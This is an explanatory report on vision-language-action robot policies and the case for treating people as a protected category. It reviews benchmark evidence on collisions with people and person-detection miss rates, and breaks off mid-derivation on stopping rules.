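# How vision-language-action models should treat humans as a protected category in action selection

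## Vision-language-action models and the proposal to protect people as a category

A vision-language-action (VLA) model is a neural network trained to turn camera images and an instruction in everyday language into robot movements. Engineers use them to run robot arms, wheeled household robots and humanoids. A single model can do jobs that once required separate programs, such as folding towels, loading a sink or packing boxes. Roboticists call any rule that picks a robot's next action from what it observes a policy, so a VLA model is a type of policy.

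Many robots controlled by vision-language-action (VLA) models work around people, but the usual training gives a person no special status over a chair or a mug. One possible remedy is for the robot to keep a separate, cautious record of where people are, and to let that record override the model's learned behavior with objects. Whether this is a good idea depends first on how the models work.

### From a request to a second of movement

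π0.5, a household model from the company Physical Intelligence, makes a convenient specimen: Black, Brown and colleagues (2025) documented it closely in *π0.5*, and its 2026 successor builds on the same design. It drives a wheeled robot with two arms, a torso lift and four cameras, one facing forward, one facing back and one on each wrist.

When someone asks a robot running π0.5 to put away the dishes, the model first works like a vision-language model (VLM), which takes in images and text and outputs text. It uses the camera images, the robot's joint positions and the request to produce a subtask in words, such as "pick up the plate". A smaller attached network, the action expert, then turns the subtask into motion. It starts from random numbers and refines them in ten passes into an action chunk, a short sequence of movements output all at once. Each chunk covers one second of motion for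 the arms, grippers, torso and wheels, in 50 steps. Simple controllers then drive the motors towards those targets "without any additional trajectory planning or collision detection".

Black and colleagues write the whole computation as a product of two probabilities:

$$\pi_\theta(a_{t:t+H},\hat{\ell}\mid o_t,\ell)=\pi_\theta(a_{t:t+H}\mid o_t,\hat{\ell})\;\pi_\theta(\hat{\ell}\mid o_t,\ell)$$

Here $o_t$ stands for the images and joint positions at time $t$, $\ell$ for the request, $\hat{\ell}$ for the subtask and $a_{t:t+H}$ for the chunk. The request affects the movement only through the subtask.

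This layout has an odd consequence for anyone standing behind the robot. π0.5 uses all four cameras to choose the subtask, but only the forward and wrist cameras to compute the movement. A person who appears only in the rear view can therefore change the robot's motion only by changing the words of the subtask. (The successor, which Ai, Amin and colleagues (2026) describe in *π0.7*, can take a rear image as a direct input.)

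Each chunk also commits the robot to a series of actions. π0.7 outputs 50 steps too, and the robot carries out 15 or 25 of them before switching to a newer chunk. Those steps take 0.3 or 0.5 seconds on most of the company's robots. The heaviest arms that Ai and colleagues describe run at 20 steps a second, so the interval can reach 1.25 seconds, in which someone walking at an ordinary pace covers about 1.75 metres.

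### What the training rewards

Engineers train VLA models mostly by imitation. An operator steers the robot through a task by remote control, the system records what the cameras picked up and how the robot moved, and training adjusts the network's weights $\theta$ until the recorded movements become likely outputs. With $\mathcal{D}$ for the collection of demonstrations, the objective is

$$\max_\theta\;\mathbb{E}_{(a_{t:t+H},\,o_t,\,\ell)\sim\mathcal{D}}\;\log \pi_\theta(a_{t:t+H}\mid o_t,\ell)$$

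This is behaviour cloning, and Li, Yin and colleagues (2026), in their survey *Vision-Language-Action Safety*, give it as the training method of most VLA models. π0.5 minimises a more elaborate version:

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[H\big(x_{1:M},f^{\ell}_\theta(o_t,\ell)\big)+\alpha\,\big\lVert \omega-a_{t:t+H}-f^{a}_\theta(a^{\tau,\omega}_{t:t+H},o_t,\ell)\big\rVert^2\Big]$$

The $H$ term measures how far the network's text output is from the recorded text, which includes the subtask labels and the movements encoded as tokens. The squared term measures the action expert's error in estimating the difference between a demonstrated chunk $a$ and random noise $\omega$, given a mixture of the two. The weight $\alpha$ multiplies the squared term and is zero in the first phase of training and ten in the second.

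No term in that expression refers to people. A five-centimetre error in the network's output gets the same penalty whether it moves the gripper over bare worktop or into someone's wrist. Annotators also draw boxes around relevant things in the images, and π0.5 learns to predict those boxes before it outputs a subtask, but a box around a person would be the same kind of output as a box around a plate.

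Such a network may still be able to recognise a person. π0.5 also trains on captioned pictures and on questions about images from the web, and it need not lose that knowledge when robot training begins. *The Case for Physical AI Safety*, a white paper from a new nonprofit called the Physical AI Safety Institute, reports that concepts from the original VLM survive robot training, though how they combine with robot actions "remains poorly understood". If operators habitually slowed down whenever someone walked past, a network that imitated them well would slow down too.

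Any care the policy takes around people therefore depends on what happens to be in the recordings, and the choice of recordings can reduce that care. For the second phase of training, Black and colleagues kept only successful episodes below a fixed length. An episode in which the operator waited a minute for a toddler to wander off would be longer and so more likely to be removed, though this is an inference from the filter and Black and colleagues did not measure any such effect. π0.7 also learns from failures and clumsy attempts, with labels to tell them apart. Ai and colleagues list labels for speed, quality and whether the robot made a mistake, and their examples of mistakes are a failed grasp and the wrong subtask. They do not list a label for crowding a bystander, although one would fit the same scheme.

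The scoring has the same gap. In the dish test for π0.5, the robot earns one point for picking up each of four items and another for putting each one in the sink, so it could jostle someone on the way and still score eight out of eight. The problem also occurs with ordinary obstacles. The policy in *VLPSA* (2026), fine-tuned only on clear paths, ran its arm into obstacles. Agarwal (2026) points out in *Multi-Link Safety Filtering for VLA Policies Around Moving Hazards* that a policy can complete its task and still knock over unrelated objects.

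### Affordances, and a rule that outranks them

A policy learns many affordances from demonstrations. An affordance is something an agent can do with a thing, such as grasping a handle or pushing a door. The psychologist James Gibson coined the word in the 1960s for what an environment offers an animal, and roboticists later adopted it. *Embodied Robot Manipulation in the Era of Foundation Models* (2025) describes a shift from recognising what an object is to inferring which actions it allows. Some systems output affordances explicitly. For example, the model in *VLAff* (Oh, Kawaharazuka and Okada, 2026) takes an image and an instruction and produces a heatmap of where to touch, a pose for the gripper and a path for the movement, all learned from first-person videos of people handling things. π0.5 produces no such map, and its affordances are implicit in its weights, which makes them harder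 to inspect or switch off.

Affordance misattribution is the error of applying an action learned for objects to a person or to something a person is holding. A robot could make this error because a forearm is about as thick as a bottle and can be gripped the same way, and a mug in someone's hand still looks like a mug on camera. The proposal to treat people as a protected category is meant to prevent this error as well as collisions.

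Under the proposal, a robot would represent people separately from objects, so that other parts of the system can respond to a person's presence. When the evidence is unclear, the robot would lean towards assuming that a person is there. A rule would rank this representation above learned affordances, so the robot would reject a movement that endangers a person, however likely that movement was to finish the task.

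Bed-making is a good test of the proposal because it is one of π0.5's standard tasks, and straightening the blanket earns a point. A lump under the blanket may be a pillow or a sleeping child, but training on demonstrations of bed-making favours smoothing it flat. A robot built to the proposal could record that the lump may be a child, and would treat it as one, leaving the blanket alone, until it had good reason not to. It would sometimes stop for a pillow, and a household will tolerate only so many of these false stops.

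The ranking is the demanding part of the proposal. A training loss like π0.5's adds its terms together, so a gain on one can offset a loss on another. Under a ranking, no number of clean dishes can make up for a blow to someone's hand. Taken literally, though, a ranking would also keep the robot from moving at all near people, because any such motion carries some risk. A workable version needs a risk threshold below which the task may go ahead and an account of wanted contact, such as helping someone out of a chair, and much of the proposal's difficulty lies in specifying these.

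The protected category here is all people, as distinct from everything else. Readers may confuse it with a protected class in discrimination law, which is a group that shares a trait such as race, sex or disability.

Parts of the idea already exist in working systems. *Human-Aware Robot Behaviour in Self-Driving Labs* (2026) describes a robot that shares an automated chemistry laboratory with human chemists. The system detects the chemist under a separate label, calculates their distance from equipment such as a fume hood, and uses both in a prompt asking a VLM whether the human is blocking the path or using the equipment. The answer determines whether the robot approaches or asks if it should wait. The system therefore represents people distinctly, but mainly to avoid interrupting them, and it relies on a yes-or-no answer from a VLM rather than a rule that overrides the arm.

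One objection to the proposal is that commercial pressure may make it unnecessary. The Physical AI Safety Institute expects developers to fix everyday failures, including collisions with people, because otherwise they "will not have a product they can sell". It would rather direct safety research at models that do well in evaluations and then cause unexpected harm. The commercial argument is persuasive for frequent accidents. It is much weaker for rare ones, such as when a lump in the bed turns out to be a child, because these may not show up in a few hundred trials or in early sales.

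### Where the priority could live

Engineers could train the policy to prioritise protecting people, either with demonstrations in which operators slow down, wait or steer around them, or with a training objective that penalises the policy for endangering someone while it practises a task. They could also enforce the priority while the robot runs. A safety filter would check each proposed action and change or block any that breaks a safety condition. A separate certified safety system, with its own sensors and the ability to stop the motors itself, would work the same way whatever the policy outputs.

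Li and colleagues' survey covers all these kinds of methods, from training under safety constraints to physical fail-safes. Protection that exists only in a network's weights fails if the network misreads the scene, and is lost if the network is replaced. *HomeBody* (Huh, Gu and colleagues, 2026) describes a common arrangement for humanoids, in which a VLM plans, a VLA model issues commands and a lower-level controller moves the body. Its own system replaces the VLA model with a library of ready-made skills that the VLM calls. This change would also remove any caution trained into the VLA model. A filter or a certified system can stay in place after such a change, but it can protect people only as well as it can detect them.

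### Why factory methods do not carry over easily

For decades, industrial robotics has kept people safe with methods that don't require a robot to recognize a person. The oldest is a fence that keeps everyone out, with a gate that stops the robot when someone opens it. Where a fence is impractical, scanners monitor the floor, and the robot slows or halts when anything approaches, so that it always has enough room to stop before contact. Arms designed to work alongside people also limit their speed and the force of any contact, so that a bump doesn't injure anyone. These methods suit what the Physical AI Safety Institute calls narrow, task-based systems, where engineers can define safety in advance.

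Most of these safeguards don't work well in a home. A kitchen can't be fenced off while people are cooking in it, and a robot that stops whenever anything is nearby could never pick up a plate. Force limits are the easiest to adapt, but a gentle push can still injure someone if the gripper holds a knife or a pan of hot oil. A household robot has to touch some things and avoid others, so it must distinguish people from objects, which factory safety mostly didn't require. Workplaces that mix people and robots pose a milder form of the same problem. Perlo, Robey and colleagues (2025) argue in *Embodied AI* that current rules for robots are poorly suited to machines that act autonomously and keep learning, because both traits undermine testing before use. Formal standards also leave gaps. The first international safety standard for two-legged robots covers only industrial workplaces, according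 to Ingold (2026) in *The Robot in Your Living Room Has No Rulebook*.

Companies are already testing and using these robots in homes and workplaces. Ingold reports that Figure AI placed its third humanoid, which has foam-padded limbs, in homes for early testing in late 2025. *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials* (Salvador, 2026) relays company figures that, by September 2026, Figure's robots were completing 56% of trials of tidying living rooms, folding towels and making beds in 30 unfamiliar homes. Physical Intelligence's *Frontier Models for Every Robot* (2026) shows partners using its models for garments, food and manufacturing, and for a wheel loader that fills dump trucks at a commercial site in Utah. The loader has no operator inside, but people may still be standing near it. Most of the applications shown ran the model in the cloud, and some had trouble with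 their network connections, which is a good reason not to rely on a remote server to stop a robot for a person.

Humanoid robots are also moving into public places. The trade site HumanoidMegaHub cites a Counterpoint Research count of more than 38,000 humanoids shipped in the first nine months of 2026, with theme parks, shops and public venues accounting for most of the third quarter's growth. The count includes humanoids that do not run on a VLA model.

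## What current robot policies do when a person is in the workspace

Most tests of robot manipulation vary the objects, the layout and the instruction, but the robot is the only thing that moves. Several benchmarks published in 2026 add a person, usually a simulated one, and learned policies do badly on them. On one set of 37 simulated tasks, the best learned policy completed the task without touching the person in 19% of attempts and touched the person in 20.7%.

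### A simulated person at the table

Those figures come from *HARP-Bench* (Zhou, Zong and colleagues, 2026), which puts a simulated robot at a table with an animated human avatar in four kinds of task. In seven "cueing" tasks, the avatar indicates what the robot should do, for instance by holding out a kitchen knife for it to put away. In ten "contribution" tasks, the avatar does part of the job, such as stacking one of three bowls. In ten "interruption" tasks, it picks up an object the robot is about to grasp, inspects it and puts it back. In ten "co-presence" tasks, it does unrelated work nearby. Many of the tasks share a skill. Bowl-stacking, for example, appears three times, each with a different kind of human activity.

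The learned policies trained on 11,100 scripted demonstrations, 300 for each task, and ran 100 episodes of every task from starting conditions not used in training. Software measured the distance between the robot's links and the avatar's body throughout. Any contact made the episode a failure, even if the robot finished the task.

Two of the policies, π0 (the predecessor of π0.5) and the much smaller SmolVLA, are VLA models. The other two, ACT and Diffusion Policy, are imitation-learning methods without a VLA model's large-scale pre-training. Zhou and colleagues also ran two hand-written programs, which they call experts, for comparison.

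| Policy | Success without collision | Episodes with a collision | Average closest approach | Time spent within 10 cm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0 | 19% | 20.7% | 9.5 cm | 8.8% |
| ACT | 10% | 10.2% | 13.3 cm | 8.0% |
| Diffusion Policy | 9% | 17.4% | 12.0 cm | 9.5% |
| SmolVLA | 6% | 21.4% | 10.4 cm | 9.3% |
| Expert with data on the person | 99% | 0.0% | 15.8 cm | 5.7% |
| Expert without it | 48% | 29.9% | 12.6 cm | 9.4% |

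These numbers are useful mainly for comparing policies that faced the same events. They are not estimates of how often a robot would hit someone in a kitchen, because the avatar plays recorded motions on cue and does not react to the arm, whereas a real person might pull a hand away or lean in without warning. In the interruption tasks, the position of the robot's gripper also triggers the avatar's reach, so the avatar gets in the way at an awkward moment by design.

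### Why the most successful policy was not the safest

π0 completed almost twice as many tasks as ACT and collided twice as often. Zhou and colleagues do not isolate the cause, but the distances offer a clue. At its closest, π0 came within 9.5 cm of the person on average, against 13.3 cm for ACT. In many of these tasks the person's hands are where the objects are, so a policy that is better at reaching objects will also bring its gripper to the person more often. An arm that fumbles its first grasp may never get that far. All four policies learned by imitation, so closeness to the person carried no penalty in training. Counted per completed task, π0 and ACT are about level, with roughly one collision for every success.

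A less capable policy is not necessarily safer. SmolVLA completed the fewest tasks and had the most collisions of the four policies, presumably because an arm that strays off course can hit someone as easily as one reaching for its target. Collision rates need to be read alongside success rates, since a robot that never moved would hardly ever hit anyone. Success rates alone are also inadequate, because they count dropping a bowl and hitting a person's forearm as the same failure.

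Little of this is due to a lack of basic skill. π0 stacked the bowls in 93% of episodes when the person worked on something else nearby. Its success fell to 32% when the person picked up a bowl to inspect it, and to 2% when the person stacked one of the bowls. When the person offered a knife, none of the four learned policies took it and put it away in any of 100 attempts.

Zhou and colleagues attribute 60–66% of the learned policies' failures to manipulation and recovery, a category that includes failing to adapt after the person has moved something. They put collisions at 22–27% of failures. (That range doesn't fit ACT, whose overall collision rate works out at about 11% of its failures, so the breakdown may rest on a different set of episodes.)

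Policies also handle interruptions poorly in *HRIBench* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a set of 13 simulated tasks in which a person gives instructions, collaborates, or intrudes and disrupts the work. Liu and colleagues trained π0.5, Nvidia's GR00T N1.5 and ACT on 50 examples of each task. π0.5 succeeded in 53% of the instruction episodes and 46% of the collaborative ones. With an intruder, the success rate of all three policies fell to 10%. They still scored perfectly for doing the steps in the right order, but they often continued the original plan after the person's intervention had made it out of date. This could bring the arm dangerously close to the person.

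### What the scripted experts suggest

The comparison between the two expert programs in HARP-Bench is the closest these studies come to testing the protected-category proposal. Both programs receive the exact positions of the objects and the state of the robot, and both use the same task-specific steps, hand-marked grasps and motion planner. Only one also receives information about the person, and it had no collisions in 3,700 episodes. The other collided in 29.9% of them, more often than any learned policy, even though it was far better at the tasks than all the learned policies.

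At first sight, this is a strong argument for a privileged representation of people, one that the rest of the system can always consult. The expert with no information about the person had the most collisions in the study, and adding that information removed them all. The informed expert avoided collisions while still spending 5.7% of its time within 10 cm of the person, which is unsurprising because some tasks require it to put things in someone's hand.

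However, the informed expert received three kinds of information: the person's pose, the start and end of each event, and the robot's current subgoal given that event. The subgoal is close to an instruction. If the person has picked up the bread, a program that receives the updated subgoal can wait for the person to return it, while a program without it may reach for the bread in the person's hand. The resulting collision comes as much from having the wrong goal as from not knowing where the person is.

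The scores for each task suggest that the extra information mattered a great deal. In the co-presence tasks, the person never changes the robot's goal, so the subgoal adds little and the pose should matter more. The uninformed expert still succeeded in 97% of these episodes, compared with 98% for the informed one. Any collision counts as a failure, so the uninformed expert collided in at most 28 of these 1,000 episodes, compared with about 1,100 across all the tasks. Nearly all its collisions therefore happened in tasks where the person gave a cue, did part of the work or interrupted the robot. In the interruption tasks, it succeeded in three of 1,000 episodes.

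The person's pose may still matter, because the bystander in the co-presence tasks may seldom have stood in the planner's way, which would make those tasks a weak test of avoidance. Separating the effects of pose and subgoal would take a third expert that receives only the pose, and ideally a fourth that receives the subgoal without the pose. Until someone runs that comparison, the result supports giving a robot a full account of what the person is doing, but it is much weaker evidence for giving it only a record of where people are. Both experts also work from perfect data, which no camera supplies.

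### Hands in the robot's path

*LIBERO-Safety* (Cui, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to testing avoidance by itself. One suite places a simulated hand, holding an object, in the space the arm has to cross. At the easiest level the hand stays still, at the next it moves, and at the hardest both the object and the grip are new to the policy. A second suite covers interaction with a simulated human stand-in, first in a standard layout, then with positions shifted, and finally with reworded instructions. Each level has five tasks, and a policy attempts each task ten times for each of three training seeds, for a total of 150 episodes per level. A safety violation ends the episode as a failure.

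π0.5 had the best overall score of the eight VLA models that Cui and colleagues tested on physical tasks. Its success rates in the two suites were:

| Suite | Level 0 | Level 1 | Level 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human interaction | 84.7% | 88.7% | 83.3% |
| Hand avoidance | 55.3% | 58.7% | 51.3% |

Avoiding a moving hand was apparently no harder than avoiding a still one, although results varied enough between seeds to hide a modest difference. The gap between the suites was much larger. π0.5 usually completed tasks with a person, but it failed almost half the time when it had to get around a hand.

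Most of those failures were not collisions. At the hardest level of hand avoidance, π0.5 collided in 10.0% of episodes and succeeded in 51.3%, so nearly 39% failed without a collision. Across the benchmark, Cui and colleagues observed arms that stopped too readily, swung back and forth until time ran out, or cleanly grasped the wrong object. A household would probably tolerate a hesitant robot longer than one that hits people, but still not for long.

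These scores also make the models look better than they would without task-specific training, because Cui and colleagues first fine-tuned them on 19,664 collision-free demonstrations from the two easier levels of each physical suite. In a separate comparison without this fine-tuning, π0.5 collided in 75.7% of episodes and succeeded in 0.7%. Fine-tuning it on demonstrations with no obstacles to avoid raised success to 18.7% but only reduced collisions to 60.3%. A policy can thus learn a task separately from learning to avoid obstacles, and ordinary demonstrations mostly teach the task.

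The source of the collision-free demonstrations makes the remaining 10.0% more interesting. A human operator marked a few key poses for each task, and a motion planner called CuRobo filled in the path between them. The planner may choose only paths that satisfy an explicit constraint, which can be written as:

$$R(t)\cap B=\varnothing\quad\text{whenever } 0\le t\le T$$

Here $R(t)$ is the space that the robot and anything it is holding occupy at time $t$, $B$ is the space that obstacles occupy, and $T$ is the duration of the movement. $R(t)$ and $B$ must never overlap. Cui and colleagues ran the planner itself as a baseline, with the exact positions that a policy has to infer from images, and it had no collisions and succeeded in 87.0% of episodes. π0.5 learned from this planner's paths, which satisfied the constraint, but it was not given the constraint itself and still hit something in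 one episode out of ten.

Training on more demonstrations reduced collisions only a little. With 50 demonstrations per task, π0.5 collided in 12.7% of episodes at the hardest hand-avoidance level, and with 500 it collided in 10.0%. That is a difference of about four collisions in 150 episodes, which could easily be chance. The result for another model, OpenVLA-OFT, is more convincing. Its collisions fell from 20.0% to 11.7% with the same increase in data. If each further tenfold increase cut collisions by the same proportion, OpenVLA-OFT would need between four and five more tenfold increases to get down to 1%, and π0.5 would need between nine and ten. These estimates are unreliable because they extrapolate from only two points per model.

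The benchmark can't show whether π0.5 treats a hand worse than it treats a jar. In the suite with obstacles standing on a table, π0.5 collided in 3.3% of episodes when the objects were unfamiliar, a third of its rate with unfamiliar hands. But a hand in mid-air, gripping something, is also a harder shape to avoid than a jar on a table. A fair test would replace the hand with an inanimate object of the same size and shape, in the same place.

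The simulated hands are also a limited substitute for people. Software generates their shapes and grips, and the benchmark's moving obstacles follow a straight line or a circle, whereas a real person may notice the robot, hesitate, or reach across it. The scoring may be lenient too. The benchmark can forbid all contact with an object or only limit the gripper's force on it. The sample task definition that Cui and colleagues print applies the force limit to the hand and the no-contact rule to a bottle of perfume. Under those rules, a robot could brush someone's fingers and still pass, whereas HARP-Bench counts any touch as a collision.

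Some tasks require the robot to touch the person. *A Physics-Consistent Benchmark for Contact-Rich Human-Robot Interaction in Assistive Care* (2026) tests this with a medical-care manikin. In 60 trials on the forearm, π0.5 never touched the intended area. It touched the wrong part of the body in 19 trials and made no contact in 40. A hand-written controller reached the right area in 57 of its 60 trials, so the task was feasible. The original scoring method still counted one π0.5 trial as a success. The study is small, but it suggests that care robots should not be judged by whether the task appears finished.

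### What practice around people changes

Zhou and colleagues tested whether demonstrations that include a person help policies work around people. They trained separate ACT policies for each of 25 tasks, one set on 7,500 demonstrations without a human avatar and the other on 7,500 with one. Training with the avatar raised average success when it was present from 10% to 15%, and barely changed success when it was absent (42% and 41%). The gain was largest when the avatar contributed to the task (10% to 18%) and smallest when it interrupted the task (5% to 8%). Even the policies trained with the avatar did far worse when it was present than when it was absent. The success rates combine finishing the task with avoiding contact, so they don't show how much of the gain came from fewer collisions.

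The same group then tested ACT policies, trained only on simulated data, on a real arm, with a real person in some trials. The task involved dropping objects into a bin. Over 30 trials of each kind, the policy trained without a person succeeded in 40% of trials when it worked alone and 13% when a person helped by doing part of the job. Training with the avatar raised the success rate with a helper to 33%. When the person interrupted by picking up or blocking an object, neither policy succeeded in any trial. The experiment measured task completion, not safety. Zhou and colleagues left out the co-presence condition because their equipment could not precisely measure the distance between person and robot. The omission is unfortunate because a protected category would have to control that distance.

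Liu and colleagues got better results with human interference on a small real arm running GR00T N1.5. After training on 20 real demonstrations of placing an object while a person interferes, the policy failed all ten trials. When they trained it on simulated demonstrations first, it succeeded in four of ten. The model and task differ from those in the bin experiment, so the better result can't be attributed to any single cause, but the real demonstrations may have helped the simulated ones carry over to the real arm. Ten trials is also a very small sample.

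The most encouraging results come from Song, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *HABIT*, who recorded 164 hours of two-armed robots working with real people. They fine-tuned π0.5 and GR00T N1.6 on about 200 episodes of each test task, recorded either with a person present or with the robot alone. In two of the tasks, sorting waste and packing boxes, the person and the robot reach into the same space. Collisions were the main failure in these two tasks for policies trained on robot-only episodes, and training on episodes with a person present sharply reduced them. When a person's arm entered the space where the robot was working, π0.5 pulled back all 92 times, while GR00T N1.6 pulled back 89% of the time when sorting waste and 95% when packing boxes.

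The operators' behaviour seems to be part of the reason this worked so much better than practice with an avatar. In an early version of the waste-sorting task, they paused the robot in place whenever the person approached, and the policy trained on those recordings frequently collided with people. When Song and colleagues told the operators to retreat instead, the policy learned to retreat. They concluded that having a person in the recordings isn't enough, and that operators must consistently demonstrate the desired behaviour. They also required operators to respond only to what the recording captured, so that every retreat had a visible cause for the network to learn from. The scripted demonstrations in HARP-Bench don't have to meet that condition.

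The success came under favourable conditions, since Song and colleagues collected all their data in one laboratory with ten people, and the person in each trial picked up items in a preset order. The robot still pulled back reliably when new people took part or people wore unfamiliar colours. It was less reliable when two people sorted waste beside it. In that test, π0.5 avoided a collision in 44 of 46 conflicts, and both collisions happened when the two people moved at the same time, which the training data had never included.

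## How often robots miss people or misjudge a coming contact

A robot can't give people priority unless it detects them. A VLA model outputs movements rather than a list of the people in view, so the best evidence of how often people are missed comes from person detectors, networks that draw a box around each person in an image. A detector's miss rate is the share of people present that it fails to detect, and its recall is the share it does detect. Both depend heavily on who the person is, what they are doing and where the camera is.

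### Which people detectors miss

Much of the evidence comes from research on self-driving cars. Li, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Bias Behind the Wheel*, ran eight detectors on 8,311 street images from vehicle cameras, after labelling the people in them by apparent age, gender and skin tone. They counted only people at least 50 pixels tall with little or nothing blocking the view, so these should have been fairly easy cases. A detection counted if the overlap between the detector's box and the true box was more than half of the total area they covered.

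| Detectors and conditions | Adults missed | Children missed |
|---|---|---|
| Average of all eight | 23.75% | 43.89% |
| Average in daylight | 18.80% | 41.25% |
| Average at night | 37.72% | 63.20% |
| Cascade R-CNN (fewest adults missed) | 5.12% | 26.57% |
| PRNet (most adults missed) | 44.69% | 61.25% |

On average, the detectors missed children 20.14 percentage points more often than adults, which is about 85% more often in relative terms. The study's summary writes the percentage-point gap as "20.14%". The gap appeared in all eight detectors, and better overall performance didn't remove it. Cascade R-CNN missed the fewest adults, but it missed children five times as often as adults. Differences by gender and skin tone were small on average, although at night the detectors missed women 3.4 percentage points more often than men.

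These detectors are now several years old, so the figures are best read as a historical baseline. An earlier paper, *Age and gender bias in pedestrian detection algorithms* (Brandão, 2019), found the same pattern. The 24 best detectors on an earlier benchmark all missed children more often than adults, at about 1.4 times the adult rate on average. Both studies included few children, with 591 among the 20,115 people with age labels in the 2023 study and about 40 in Brandão's.

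Li, Chen and colleagues suggest that size is part of the explanation, since children take up fewer pixels and detectors struggle with small figures. That should matter less in a kitchen, where a child two metres away fills much of the image. But Brandão offers two other explanations that would still apply indoors: children are rarer than adults in training pictures, and they spend more time running, sitting and bending down to pick things up.

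Posture and obstructions affect the detection of adults too. *Beyond Overall Accuracy* (Khoshkdahan, Akbari and colleagues, 2025) tested eight detectors, including three versions of the then-new YOLOv12, on 194,909 pedestrians in European cities. The average miss rate was 22.5%. It was 21.1 percentage points higher when a hip, knee or ankle was hidden than when it was visible. The difference was 12.2 points for joints in the arms and shoulders, and 4.7 points for the eyes, ears and nose. These effects overlap, because whatever hides a knee usually hides the ankle as well. This is a problem for household robots, because counters, tables and beds hide the lower body.

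The detectors' miss rate was also 6.8 percentage points higher for people standing with their legs together than for people in a walking stance, and it was higher for people seen from the side than for those seen from the front or back. Khoshkdahan and colleagues found nearly the same differences when they repeated the analysis using only people more than 110 pixels tall, so small size doesn't explain them.

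A detector's miss rate also depends on the confidence cut-off that engineers choose. The detector gives each box a confidence score, and the system discards boxes that score below the cut-off. The smaller general-purpose YOLOv12 missed 5.9% of people when Khoshkdahan and colleagues kept every box, 19.8% with a cut-off of 0.25 and 62.0% with a cut-off of 0.75. A robot designed to assume a person is present when a detection is uncertain would use a low cut-off, although how low depends on how much uncertainty to allow. A lower cut-off also produces more false detections, such as a coat on a hook mistaken for a person, but the published comparison doesn't report how many each setting produced.

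### People who are lying down, kneeling or only partly in view

Detectors do much better with people who stand upright in good light. *An Affordable AI-Integrated Smart Cane for Multimodal Mobility Assistance* (2026) describes a camera-equipped cane for blind users that detected people with a recall of 0.91 in about 120 indoor encounters. *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M* (2025) reports consistently high recall for YOLO11 detectors on two large collections of photographs of people. Missed detections might be a modest problem for a robot that met only standing adults in good light, but people at home and at work also kneel, sit and lie down.

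Workers on building sites routinely kneel and bend. In *Auditing Quality Filters for Long-Tail Human Data Curation*, Agarwal, Sekar and Vemula (2026) studied how such poses affect the detection of people, for a company whose robots work among solar-panel crews. They rendered 200 simulated construction scenes with the same human figures in the same places, first standing and then in poses taken from site images. The change of pose cut the detector's recall by about 17 points.

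A crouching person is also shorter in the image, so Agarwal and colleagues matched the heights of the boxes for a subset of 130 people who were clear of one another. The gap in that subset fell from 29 points to 18 when they shrank the standing figures, and to 25 when they enlarged the posed ones. Most of the difficulty therefore came from something other than height, such as the unfamiliar outline or the body parts a crouch hides. The detector had learned from only 200 construction images after general training, so a better one might have a smaller gap. A second detector, with no construction training, also did worse on the posed figures across the full set of scenes.

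The same group found a likely reason why such gaps persist. Their automatic labelling system estimates the position of each worker's joints and throws out uncertain estimates, which are more common when someone is kneeling or doubled over. By four different measures, these poses passed the filter at about a quarter to two-thirds the rate of other poses. They made up 84 of the 3,762 remaining examples. Agarwal and colleagues haven't yet checked the rejected examples by hand, so the exact rates are uncertain. They propose training the detector on the box around the person, which can still be accurate when the joints are unclear.

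Training examples matter even more for people lying down. Kramer, Wachenfeld and von Stryk (2026), in *TriSAR-3D and PaintFusion*, recorded people 5 to 30 metres away, indoors and outdoors, with a laser scanner, an ordinary camera and a thermal camera. They scored ten detectors by average precision, which runs from 0 to 100. It isn't a miss rate, because false detections and boxes placed inaccurately in three dimensions lower it as well as missed people. The detectors scored 1.6 to 23.8 for people lying down and 41.2 to 71.0 for people walking.

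When Kramer and colleagues removed everyone lying down from the training data, all ten detectors' scores for that pose fell to between 0.0 and 0.3. This included the detectors with a thermal camera, even though a warm body should stand out from a cold floor. Scores for people walking barely changed in most cases, and overall scores fell only modestly, so a developer who checked only the overall score could easily miss the problem. For a robot that makes beds or works around someone who has fallen, this may be the most worrying result in the detection literature. Radar isn't an easy solution either. *Reliable Quasi-Static Post-Fall Floor-Occupancy Detection Using Low-Cost Millimetre-Wave Radar* (2026) notes that a person lying still on the floor is harder for radar to pick out than one who is moving.

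There is less evidence on wheelchair users. *PMMA* (2026), a set of images of people with mobility aids, tests whether detectors can tell different groups apart. Cane users were the hardest to detect correctly, and the detectors often confused wheelchair users with people using walkers. This confusion would be harmless under a protected category that covers everyone, because both labels mean a person is there. The scores therefore don't measure how often an ordinary detector would miss a wheelchair user altogether, which designers of household robots would need to know.

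At close range, the image may contain only part of a body. *Human3R* (2025) presents a system that reconstructs people's bodies from video, using the head as its main cue. It sometimes misses people whose head is outside the frame or hidden behind something. The street detectors had the most trouble when the legs weren't visible, so which missing body parts cause errors depends on the method as well as the scene. A robot arm's wrist camera will often show only a person's forearm, and neither street scenes nor whole-body reconstruction tests that case well.

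### From a missed person to a missed stop

A missed detection is dangerous only if it changes what the robot does. In *Decision-Level Error Attribution and Depth-Aware Safety Evaluation of Monocular RGB Human Tracking*, Taiwo and Ekechi (2026) measured this effect for a simple decision, whether to stop or proceed. They added simulated robots to public video of pedestrians from fixed, elevated cameras. Each robot was a stationary disc with a radius of 30 centimetres, and the robots were placed at one-metre intervals across the scene. For every robot, pedestrian and moment, they compared the decision based on the camera with the correct decision given the person's true position.

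They tested two stopping rules. The planar rule uses a person's full distance across the ground from the edge of the robot, while the lateral rule uses only the sideways part and ignores depth, which a single camera estimates poorly:

$$d=\lVert \mathbf{p}-\mathbf{r}\rVert-R,\qquad d_{\text{lat}}=\lvert(\mathbf{p}-\mathbf{r})\cdot\mathbf{e}\rvert-R$$

Here $\mathbf{p}$ is the person's position, $\mathbf{r}$ is the robot's, $R$ is the robot's radius and $\mathbf{e}$ is a unit vector pointing sideways across the camera's view. The robot stops when the distance falls below a threshold $\tau$. One component of a distance can't be longer than the whole, so $d_{\text{lat}}$ is never larger than $d$. The lateral rule therefore stops the robot whenever the planar rule does, and with accurate positions it never misses a danger.

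It also stops for a great many people who are nowhere near the robot. Someone directly in front of it has almost no sideways distance, even from ten metres away. The planar rule stops for people inside a disc of area $\pi(\tau+R)^2$, and the lateral rule for people inside a strip of area $2(\tau+R)D$, where $D$ is the depth of the scene. If people are spread evenly, the share of the lateral rule's stops that are justified is the ratio of the two areas:

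$$\frac{\pi(\tau+R)^2}{2(\tau+R)D}=\frac{\pi(\tau+R)}{2D}$$

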